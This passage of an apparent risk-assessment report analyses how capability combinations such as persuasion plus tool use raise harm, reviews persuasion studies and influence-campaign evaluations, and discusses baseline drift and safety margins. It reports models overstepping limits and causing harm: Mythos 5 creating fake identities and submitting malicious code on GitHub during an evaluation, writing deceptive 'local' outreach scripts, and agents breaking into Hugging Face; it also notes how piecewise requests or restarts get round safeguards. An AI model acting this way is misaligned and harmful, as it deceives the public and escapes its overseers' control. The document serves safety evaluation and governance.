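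A developer could test the competing explanations by running the older and newer models on a closed copy of the network. Both models would get the same impossible tasks, with and without a message channel, and with short and long budgets. If the older model also attacked outside targets whenever it had the channel, containment and propensity would be enough to explain the incident. If only the newer model did so, and only with long budgets, the developer would have direct evidence of an interaction and an estimate of its size.

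## Persuasion combined with tool use

Researchers can test a cyberattack on a closed copy of a company's network, which reacts much as the real network would. They can't simulate how a person changes their mind as accurately, so it is harder to find out whether a persuasive model becomes disproportionately riskier when it gains tools. The main experiments with real people test only conversation, while the tests of whole influence campaigns use simulated people.

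Consider an older model that writes persuasive messages but works only in a chat window. Its successor writes equally well and can also search the web, collect personal details, run social media accounts and send messages. These tools could increase the harm in four ways:

- The successor can target people better, by tailoring its messages to them or by picking those who are easiest to persuade.
- It can look up facts, so its messages may contain more information or more accurate information.
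- It can contact many more people.
- It can return to the same person for weeks and build up trust.

Tailoring, information and repeated contact affect *persuasion per person*, the chance that someone who receives the messages changes their mind. Running accounts and sending messages mainly affect *reach*, the number of people who receive the messages.

Tool use is partly an affordance, since somebody has to give the model a browser and accounts, and partly a capability, since the model has to keep going when a platform bans an account. An older model might achieve much less with the same tools.

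### Reach multiplied by persuasion

If a campaign reaches N people and each has a chance p of changing their mind, it changes N × p minds on average. Suppose better writing raises p from 2 to 3 percent, and tools raise N from 1,000 to 50,000. The table shows how many people change their minds.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 20 | 1,000 |
| Persuasive writing | 30 | 1,500 |

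The interaction term is 1,500 − 1,000 − 30 + 20 = 490. In general, if writing raises p₁ to p₂ and tools raise N₁ to N₂, the term is

N₂p₂ − N₂p₁ − N₁p₂ + N₁p₁ = (N₂ − N₁)(p₂ − p₁)

which here is 49,000 × 0.01.

A developer using the additive argument would add the 980 that tools contribute with ordinary writing to the persuasive older model's 30 and get 1,010, about two thirds of the true figure. The error is much smaller than in the cyber example because even ordinary writing persuades some people.

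If persuasive writing worked no better than ordinary writing, the interaction would be zero, but tools would still multiply the number of changed minds by 50. A developer could therefore correctly report that persuasion and tool use don't interact and still be about to release a far more harmful model. To detect the added harm, the developer would need to estimate how many people the model can reach.

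The formula also assumes that tools don't change how much the model persuades each person. That may be wrong if personal details or extra information make each message more convincing.

### Debates with and without personal details

In a randomised trial, Salvi and colleagues tested how access to someone's personal details affects persuasion. They released it as a preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), and later published it in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The 820 participants debated online with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In some debates, the opponent received information about the participant. The information included gender, age and political affiliation, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion. Each debate had three turns, and nobody told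 the participants which kind of opponent they had.

Each condition had 150 debates. The researchers compared how likely participants were to agree more with their opponent afterwards, using debates between two people without personal details as the baseline.

| Opponent | Personal details | Change in the odds of greater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 81.7% higher (confidence interval 26.3% to 161.4%) |
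| GPT-4 | No | 21.3% higher, not statistically significant |
| Human | Yes | No significant change; views tended to harden |

An 81.7 percent increase in the odds is a smaller percentage increase in probability. If 30 percent of people moved towards a human opponent's position, about 44 percent would move towards GPT-4's position when it had their personal details, and about 34 percent when it did not.

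These results compare GPT-4 with human debaters, so they don't directly measure what personal details added to GPT-4. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 suggests that the details raised its odds by about half, but given the published uncertainty, the effect could be anything from almost nothing to more than a doubling. One significant result and one non-significant result are not enough to show that the two conditions differ.

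Human debaters showed no benefit from being given personal details, but GPT-4 seems to have used the same details well. A developer who tests a new source of data with an older model that can't exploit it could therefore underestimate the danger.

### Why a larger study found something different

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people. The researchers had 19 models discuss 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Some models had received extra training to make them persuasive.

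Such post-training, which adjusts a model after its main training, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and changing the prompt instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. The researchers concluded that these methods are likely to matter more than personalisation or larger models to how persuasive current and near-future models are.

The two studies could both be right. Salvi and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 could beat human debaters, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. Personal details can make a model more persuasive and still help much less than training does. The 81.7 percent from personal details can't be compared directly with the 51 percent from training because the percentages are on different scales.

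Sample size is another likely reason. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50 percent, two groups of 150 people give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points, while two groups of 38,000 give the same chance of detecting a difference of about one point. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance.

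The benefit of personal details may also depend on what the model can already do. GPT-4 might have used them to choose which argument to make. A newer model trained to persuade might make all the strong arguments anyway, so the details would add less. In that case, the interaction between personalisation and persuasive training would be negative. This is only a possible explanation, but a developer could test it by giving a model the same personal details before and after the training.

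The larger study deserves more weight on the average effect in a political conversation because it covers many more models and issues. It gives a developer little reason to expect a large increase in persuasion per person just because a new model can see someone's age and party. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of persuasion. For example, a message asking someone to transfer money could succeed because it names their manager, even if knowing their party may not help much in an argument about taxes.

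### What a search tool might add

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the successful methods worked by exploiting the models' ability to find and use information quickly. If so, a search tool might increase a model's persuasiveness more by supplying facts about the issue than by finding information about the listener. The review similarly raises the possibility that voters change their preferences simply because they have seen information about the candidates' policies.

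However, where the methods made models more persuasive, they also systematically made their claims less accurate. A search tool could reduce this problem by letting the newer model check its claims, but it could also help the model mislead people with true but one-sided facts. Developers should therefore measure accuracy and persuasion separately when they compare a model with and without search. A model that changes more minds with accurate, balanced information may not be harmful.

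Search may also add very little, since recent models can already provide a lot of information about most political issues without it. Search would probably matter more for events after a model's training ended, or for local matters such as a school closure.

### When the model gathers the details itself

Experiments in which researchers give a model personal data only approximate tool use. A model with tools has to find the right person, judge which sources to believe, and decide which information is useful. It could confuse two people with the same name and send a message that fits neither, in which case an experiment that supplied correct details would overstate what the model can do. The experiment would understate it if the model found something much more useful than demographic data, such as a complaint the person posted that morning.

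One study in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* comes a little closer. The researchers told models to get personal information from users in conversation and then include sponsored content in their messages. With GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, 13 percent more participants reported that the model had influenced them than in the condition without adverts.

This study shows that a model can collect details and use them in the same conversation, but it doesn't measure how much collecting them helped. The adverts might have had the same effect without any personal information. Testing this would require a condition in which the model shows everyone the same adverts. The result also depends on self-reports, and manipulation works best on people who don't notice it. Finally, the model collected details by asking users questions, which is different from searching for information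 about someone who has never spoken to it.

None of these experiments let the model choose its audience, though choosing an audience may be the most valuable use of personal data. Suppose one person in ten has a 10 percent chance of changing their mind and the rest never will. An older model that contacts 10,000 people at random persuades about 100. A newer model that can identify the people who can be persuaded, and contacts 10,000 of them, persuades about 1,000 with the same messages. A trial that randomly assigns people to a model would find no difference between the two, because the newer model could not choose whom to contact.

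Experiments with a single short conversation are also weak evidence about the effects of repeated contact. If each message independently has a 1 percent chance of persuading someone, ten messages have a 9.6 percent chance. The true figure is probably lower, since a person who ignores the first message is likely to ignore the others. But it could be higher if a newer model uses the early messages to gain the person's trust and asks for something only in the tenth.

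### Anthropic's influence-campaign test

Anthropic's system cards for its 2026 models report a test that combines persuasion with tools. The company grades harmful manipulation in two tiers, separate from its tiers for cyber risk. Anthropic places a model in Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors.

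Tier 2 requires much more. The model must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10 percent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust, and change people's beliefs over a long period without their knowledge. A model that can run the campaign but can't influence individuals in this way, or the reverse, does not qualify.

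In the test, the model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. It has tools for creating and buying accounts, posting, and tracking results. The platforms ban some accounts and limit how quickly the model can act, so it has to adapt. In one scenario, the model poses as many ordinary citizens to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate. In the other, it looks for divisions between groups in a country and writes emotional messages to deepen them.

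Anthropic made the test harder before it released Opus 5. The model now has to obtain phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts, and it can read the replies to its posts. The person running the campaign may change its objective halfway through. The larger campaigns involve more false identities, platforms and time.

Anthropic runs the test on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. This shows what a model could do if its refusal training failed. Each score is out of 32 points and is the median of eight attempts at the hardest level.

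| Model | Discouraging voters | Deepening divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 and about the same as Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. The next model in the table, Mythos 5.1, weakened this inability premise. It scored 5.5 and 5 points higher than Mythos 5, which put it in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2.

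Anthropic nevertheless called the Tier 2 result inconclusive, for two reasons. First, the test appears to be saturated, meaning that the model scores so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes ability levels near the threshold. Mythos 5.1 has only 2.5 points left to gain in one scenario and 3.5 in the other. A successor far better at running campaigns could therefore raise the scores by less than Mythos 5.1 did, and a developer looking only at the size of the increase would conclude that progress had slowed.

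The other reason is that Claude plays the people the campaign is trying to influence. Testing whether a person comes to trust the model, and whether they still hold a new belief a month later, requires human participants. Simulated people might be easier or harder to persuade than real ones.

It is fair to call the result "inconclusive", but that is not evidence that the model is below the threshold. The two reasons it is inconclusive also affect different parts of the claim. Using a simulated audience seriously limits how well the test can measure persuasion per person, but is less of a problem for testing whether the model can open accounts, replace the ones it loses and keep a campaign running. Mythos 5.1's scores are therefore fairly good evidence that it can do more of the operational work than Mythos 5, although real platforms may detect false accounts in ways the simulation doesn't.

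The scores don't measure how much of the improvement came from better writing. In other tests, some of Mythos 5.1's largest gains were in computer use and long tasks, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better handling of the tools. A developer could check by having Mythos 5 write the posts while Mythos 5.1 runs the accounts, and then swapping their roles. Adding the two ordinary versions, in which one model does everything, would complete a two-by-two test. The developer could also show posts by both models to human volunteers, who would be better judges of the writing than Claude is.

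### Requests for part of a campaign

With their normal training, the models refused to take part in either scenario. This suggests they would refuse someone who asks for a whole campaign, but an operator can ask for one piece at a time and combine the pieces with ordinary software.

In its tests of election-related requests, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to write voter outreach scripts that would seem to come from local people. The model recognised that this could be deceptive but wrote them anyway. Adding the standard instructions from Anthropic's chat product prevented this. Mythos 5.1 repeatedly refused to create a list of supporters with invented identities, but described how to make one while refusing. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at recognising when a harmless-looking request could serve a harmful purpose. For example, it declined to write fictional people's reactions to a debate because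 someone could use them as templates for a fake grassroots campaign.

A single release can also make a model more capable and weaken its safeguards. Opus 5.5, released in September, is an example. On the influence-campaign test, its helpful-only version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that the normal version had got worse at handling long conversations about influence operations. Each change multiplies the other's effect on expected harm, so a developer should consider them together.

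### From simulated people to real ones

*IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes a system that simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. The system separately records who planned each action, which simulated people saw the result, and how their beliefs changed, so a developer can see whether a newer model did better by reaching more people or by having more effect on each of them. But the changes in belief depend on how the researchers configured the simulated population, so adding agents makes the estimate of reach more detailed without making the estimate of persuasion more realistic.

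There is already some evidence that models can operate false identities, one part of a persuasion campaign, on a real platform. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, during a July evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. The incident does not show how many people models could persuade.

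People have also used AI in real influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one from Russia and one from Iran. Between them, the operators invented journalists and a think tank to spread political messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came out in June, so the evidence from most of that period is about older models.

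DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but notes that whether these campaigns affect public opinion is still an open question. A developer should therefore not measure harm by the number of posts or accounts. If hardly anyone reads an older model's 1,000 posts, a newer model's 50,000 may have little effect too. But the developer should not assume that the effect will remain small, because the newer model may also be better at finding an audience.

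### Measuring the two parts separately

Developers cannot ethically test a deceptive political campaign on the public, but they can estimate its reach in a closed simulation and measure persuasion per person with volunteers. They can run both tests on the older and the newer model.

The experiment with volunteers would need at least four conditions. The model would have no tools in the first, a search tool for the topic in the second, and accurate personal details supplied by the researchers in the third. In the fourth, it would search for personal details itself, with the volunteers' consent. If the last two conditions gave similar results, supplying the details would be a reasonable proxy for letting the model search for them. Some volunteers could talk to the model once and others for several weeks, and the researchers could ask about their views again a month after the last conversation.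 At the end, the researchers would explain what the model had been trying to do and correct any false claims it had made.

Multiplying the results gives a rough estimate of the harm, which is probably too high. Paid study participants will read the messages, while most people on social media scroll past them. If only one person in 20 read the successor's messages in the earlier example, the successor would change 75 minds instead of 1,500. The people who are easiest to reach may also be unusually easy or hard to persuade, so the developer should test several groups instead of relying on one average.

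Separating the two parts also helps the developer choose a safeguard. Limiting the successor to 2,000 people would reduce the number of changed minds from 1,500 to 60, while undoing the improvement in its writing would reduce it only to 1,000. For a campaign aimed at millions of voters, limits on accounts and messages are therefore likely to be more effective than making the model slightly less persuasive. Such limits would do almost nothing to stop a criminal who wants to deceive one finance director. To assess that risk, the developer needs to know how much more often the newer model succeeds when it can look up the director's colleagues and write to the director every day for a month.

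## Making the overall judgement

After testing the new combinations, a developer has to combine the results with the old assessment, compare the total risk with the level it is willing to accept, and decide how much of the old assessment to keep. A reviewer of the developer's work has to make the same judgement, usually with less information.

### Four ways to use the old assessment

The developer can keep the old assessment unchanged, add scenarios to it for the new combinations, restrict an affordance so that nobody can use a dangerous combination, or assess the whole model from scratch. The developer must still decide separately whether to release the model, because a new assessment, or the old one with a single scenario added, may show that it is too dangerous.

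It makes sense to carry the assessment over unchanged if, for every hazard scenario, one older system already had everything the scenario requires, to at least the same degree as the new model, and the old risk estimate still looks right. This is most likely when the new model is weaker than one the developer has already assessed. The assessment shouldn't be carried over unchanged for the successor to the older cyber model, because no older system could carry out an attack unattended.

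Adding scenarios works when there are few new combinations and the developer can test each one from start to finish. The developer keeps the old figures for break-ins and errors, and tests unattended attacks separately to produce a new figure. But a developer that adds a dozen scenarios is writing a new assessment piece by piece, possibly without anyone checking that the pieces fit together.

Restricting an affordance is the natural choice when the combination adds too much risk and the developer controls one of its ingredients. Anthropic, for example, passes flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that these safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. For Fable 5.1, which was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would keep blocking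 some harmless work.

A restriction fails if users can restore what the developer took away, for example by saving the model's notes and restarting it. A restriction on customers also doesn't limit the developer's own use. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test for which OpenAI had switched off one model's cyber filters.

A developer needs a fresh assessment when many premises of the old safety case have failed, when no older system is a reasonable match, or when an incident has cast doubt on the old estimate. The developer can still use what it already knows. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote a separate risk argument that covered the model's training, its uses, and abilities such as keeping secrets, with experience from earlier models as one piece of evidence among several. The conclusion of a fresh assessment has to convince a reader who doesn't start from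 the predecessor's rating.

### Whether the successor stays within the limit

Suppose the developer of the cyber model will accept up to $4 million of expected harm a year. Its successor has three risk scenarios, with expected annual harms of $2 million from break-ins by skilled criminals, $1 million from errors on long tasks and $20 million from unattended attacks. The total is $23 million, almost six times the limit. The additive argument counts only the first two scenarios, so it gives a total of $3 million, which is within the limit.

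Break-ins and errors already account for $3 million of the $4 million allowed, so unattended attacks can add at most $1 million. If the estimate of $20 million in harm from these attacks is right, a safeguard has to prevent at least 95 percent of it. The table shows the total harm that would remain, in millions of dollars, under that estimate and if the true figure is $40 million.

| Harm from unattended attacks that the safeguard prevents | Total if the joint scenario carries 20 | Total if it carries 40 |
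|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 43 |
| 90% | 5 | 7 |
| 95% | 4 | 5 |
| 98% | 3.4 | 3.8 |

A safeguard that prevents 90 percent leaves 5, and the successor fails. One that prevents 95 percent leaves 4, and the successor just passes. But if the developer's estimate for the joint scenario was half the true value, the 95 percent safeguard also leaves 5, and the successor fails.

An error of that size would not be surprising. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts arrive at such figures by first estimating each step of a scenario without AI, using historical rates, past incidents and expert review, and then estimating how much AI adds. To test the review, the researchers sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to judge, after changing three of them and the reasons for them. A developer could test its own reviewers the same way. If a reviewer accepts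 a figure that someone has secretly doubled, their approval of the 20 would be weak evidence for it, because they might also have approved 40.

The safeguard's effectiveness is uncertain too. If it misses 5 of 100 test attacks, its true miss rate could be from about 2 to 11 percent, and at 11 percent the total is 5.2 million. Even if the safeguard does block 95 percent of requests, about 40 percent of criminals will get through at least once if each makes ten independent attempts. The joint scenario then contributes about 8 million to a total of 11 million. The 95 percent therefore has to be the share of harm prevented, which a developer can't learn from the share of requests blocked alone.

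A developer should therefore ask how wrong its figures could be before the answer changes. With a 95 percent safeguard, any underestimate of the joint scenario puts the successor over the limit. With a 98 percent safeguard, the joint scenario could reach 50 million, two and a half times the estimate, before the total exceeded the limit of 4.

Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of this kind because risk estimates are uncertain and tests may not draw out everything a model can do. They suggest setting a threshold at about halfway to human expert level for models whose weights anyone can download. They also think some thresholds should be set without counting safeguards, because people can get around safeguards or remove them with further training. The successor counts as 23 under that rule, however good its filter is. The rule seems right for a downloadable model, which the developer can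 never take back, but too strict for a model that the developer runs on its own computers and can withdraw or give a better filter.

Developers can commit to a safety margin without being able to measure it. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning well before a larger model reached a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods.

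A recent disagreement shows how much the margin matters near a limit. Under Anthropic's policy, one way for a model to meet the threshold for automated research is to contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate that AI research inside the company was going about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. The policy distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers, so METR's estimate and the threshold may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 is poor evidence that the speedup is below 2.

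The developer can also divide the limit in advance. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a *risk budget*, which limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute to the total. In the cyber example, the choice of components matters because a budget of 2 for cyber skill and 1 for autonomy leaves out the risk from combining them, which is the mistake in the additive argument. The developer could instead budget 2 for break-ins, 1 for errors and 1 for unattended attacks, which result from the combination. This gives the team building the safeguard a specific target.

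### How small increases add up

*Baseline drift* is a gradual rise in the risk a developer accepts, which happens when it compares each model only with the one before. The older cyber model causes $2 million of expected harm a year. Suppose eight releases follow, each 10 percent riskier than the last, and the developer calls every increase immaterial. The risk after the eighth is

2 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 4.3

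This is more than double the starting figure and over the limit of 4, although no single release added more than $0.4 million. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 about 11 weeks apart on average. At that pace, eight releases would take about 20 months.

Drift can also hide an interaction. Suppose each release makes a model 10 percent more skilled and 10 percent more autonomous, and the risk of an unattended attack is proportional to the product of the two. The risk then rises by 21 percent per release. Adding the two effects gives 20 percent, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. But after eight releases, skill and autonomy have each grown by 114 percent. Adding those increases puts the risk at 3.3 times its starting level, when it is actually 4.6 times.

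Tests against the previous model are unlikely to catch this. If the older model completes a test attack 20 percent of the time and its successor 22 percent, the developer needs about 6,500 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. After eight increases of 10 percent each, the rate is 43 percent, and about 60 runs each of the first and last models are enough. Risk grades are no more sensitive. If one grade covers a tenfold range, the risk can rise by 10 percent 24 times without leaving it. For example, Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's risk "very low" but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, which is a rise within a grade.

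Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, which happens when risk rises by a constant percentage each time. They are most concerned about developers that justify a downloadable model by comparing it with their own previous one, and call this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They add in a note that marginal risk comparisons in general can have the same effect.

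Mowshowitz has the same worry about models that stay on their developer's computers. In the November exercise on scientific tasks, graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without Mythos 5.2, almost 80 percent more than the 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, which had come out in September. He describes the results as a modest improvement and comments that "the frog continues to boil".

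### Comparisons with competitors

Drift can also spread between companies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of 13 organisations and found that at least six referred to risk relative to competitors' models. A company that makes this comparison might weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. If many companies each allow a small increase in risk, the total risk may rise without anyone noticing. A single careless company could also set off a faster decline in safeguards, as others weaken theirs to keep up.

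Williams and colleagues list conditions under which a company's weaker safeguards against misuse would leave the total risk unchanged. Criminals must know about a rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models often have complementary strengths. If it doesn't hold, the two companies' models can create more risk together than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose a rival sells a model that finds software flaws very well but can't work for long. A company whose newer model can work for twenty hours can't justify dropping its cyber filters by pointing to the rival, since a criminal could use the rival's model to find the flaws and the newer one to run the attack.

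They also use an asbestos example to show how marginal reasoning can fail. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully claim that its own mine made no difference. The five marginal risks add up to zero, even though the mines together caused the disease. Courts in some countries would hold every company liable.

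### Three remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for drift is a *fixed reference*, an older model or date with which the developer compares every later release. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had met one of its research thresholds. It therefore kept a commitment to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model met the threshold. Anthropic's current policy also uses a fixed reference in its threshold for novel weapons, where the example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

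The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the drawbacks of a fixed standard. Such a standard could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it does not account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. A reference model also becomes less useful as it ages. When every new model is far ahead of it, the comparison no longer separates an acceptable model from a dangerous one, and the developer may no longer be able to run the old model on new tests.

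A developer should state which reference it uses, because the same model could look dangerous against one and harmless against another. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' policies and found that they did not consistently specify whether they were comparing a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

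An *absolute limit*, such as the 4 million in the example, stays the same when the predecessor changes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The range between the two nuclear figures leaves room for judgement, and AI developers could usefully include a similar range in their own limits.

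The obvious drawback of an absolute limit is that it requires an absolute estimate of risk. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend on context, so it is easier to tell whether one model is riskier than another than to estimate the risk of either. If the developer knows the successor's risk only to within a factor of ten, it can't tell whether that risk is below a limit of 4 million. The limit also has to specify whether it applies to each model or to all of a developer's models together. If it applies to each model, a developer selling five, each causing separate harm just under the limit, could be responsible for almost 20 million.

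An absolute limit can also be hard for one company to keep. Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This may be true, but every company can make the same argument, and the decline that Williams and colleagues describe could begin that way. As partial protection, the policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If a comparison with other companies plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve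 the report.

*Periodic full assessment* limits how long drift can continue unnoticed. At the pace of the Mythos releases, up to three new versions could come out in the six months that Anthropic allows between Risk Reports. If each raised the risk by 10 percent, the total increase would be about a third. Full assessment requires a lot of specialist work, and a dangerous model could still do harm before the next report is due. It also works only if the assessors estimate the risk again from the evidence, because adjusting the last report's rating would be another comparison with a predecessor.

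A developer can combine the three with fairly little effort. It can run a small set of end-to-end tests on a fixed older model and every new one, use an absolute limit for the decision, and check both the tests and the limit at each full assessment.

### Incremental and whole-system assessment

The practical case for incremental assessment is strong. Most of what a developer learned about the last model is still true of the next one, and testing time is short. A team that spends six weeks repeating old tests has less time to test the twenty-hour attack that only the new model can attempt. One new capability can also create thousands of combinations, more than even a full assessment can cover. A team therefore has to choose which ones to test whether it starts from nothing or updates the last assessment, and a list of changes at least helps it choose.

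Comparison is sometimes the only measurement available. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often they can't score either one against the right answers, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to establish or never become clear. The paper therefore proposes estimating the difference between the two. Comparison can also cancel some errors. If poor instructions halve both models' scores, from 20 to 10 percent for the older model and from 30 to 15 percent for the newer one, the newer model still scores one and a half times as high. But an error cancels only if it affects both models equally, and a test set-up designed for the older model may hold the newer one back more.

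One reason to assess the whole system is that some hazards don't belong to any single part. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress that an AI system usually consists of models, ordinary software, hardware and human operators. A general-purpose model can cause harm only when someone uses it in some setting for some purpose. Habli and colleagues propose a safety case that links arguments about ethics, the wider system, models built for one purpose and general-purpose models, so that a claim in one argument can change a claim in another.

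One of their examples is a system that recommends treatments for sepsis in intensive care. It might make a serious mistake, such as recommending a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Suppose an older version makes serious mistakes in 1 percent of cases and doctors catch nine out of ten, so 1 patient in 1,000 gets the wrong treatment. A newer version makes half as many mistakes, but the doctors have come to trust it and catch only half of its mistakes, so 1 patient in 400 gets the wrong treatment. The harm is two and a half times as high, even though the model is better on every test and the doctors have the same training. An update that lists only what changed in the model would report an improvement.

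Feakins and colleagues add that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. They object to proposals to split the safety case for an AI model into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training, because the stages affect each other. Habli helped write both papers, so the papers represent one school of thought more than two independent ones. The 737 MAX is better evidence for their view, because its reviewers assessed individual changes adequately but missed their combined effect.

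Defenders of whole-system assessment acknowledge that it has weaknesses. Habli and colleagues note that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. The review into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft found that, without the right attitude, a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise. If nobody will read a whole-system assessment critically, a short update that does get a critical reading is better.

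The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest, and neither expects anyone to test every combination. Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep a safety case up to date throughout a system's life, which means reusing most of it. Habli and colleagues build their safety case from modules.

Incremental and whole-system assessments differ in what a developer may assume about a combination that nobody has examined. An incremental assessment takes the interaction term to be zero unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise, while a whole-system assessment treats it as unknown until the developer gives a reason to think it is small. For the successor, the incremental default gives a total of 3 and permits release, whereas the whole-system default gives no total until someone has considered the overnight attack.

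The better default depends partly on how often an update misses something important. Suppose a full assessment costs $2 million more than an update and catches every harmful combination the update would miss, and each of these would cause $20 million of harm. The full assessment is worth the extra money if more than one release in ten has such a combination. If it catches only half of them, the threshold rises to one in five. Nobody has good figures for this rate, but developers could start collecting them. After each incident, they could check whether the last update had listed the abilities involved and whether anyone had considered them together.

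Until then, developers can reasonably decide how much to reassess by looking at which kind of ability has changed. Better translation of one language affects few other abilities, so updating the earlier assessment is probably enough. Working unattended for longer, memory, new tools and coordination with other agents can make almost every older ability more dangerous. When a release brings a large gain in one of these, the developer should have to show that the interactions are small. If the harm could be catastrophic, the developer should by default have to show this even for modest gains, because an irreparable loss can't be expressed as a sum of money.

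### Questions for a reviewer

1. For each hazard scenario, which single older system had everything the scenario requires, and did its assessment cover that scenario?
2. Which conclusions relied on something the older model couldn't do, and what supports them now?
3. Which new combinations did the developer test from start to finish, and why did it leave out the others?
4. How large an interaction could those tests have missed?
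5. How far wrong could the estimate of the joint scenario, or of the safeguard, be before the total exceeds the limit?
6. How does the new model compare with the oldest reference model, as well as with the last one?
7. Does the assessment cover the people who use and supervise the model, and the developer's own use of it?
8. What result would have led the developer not to release the model, and did it write that down before it ran the tests?
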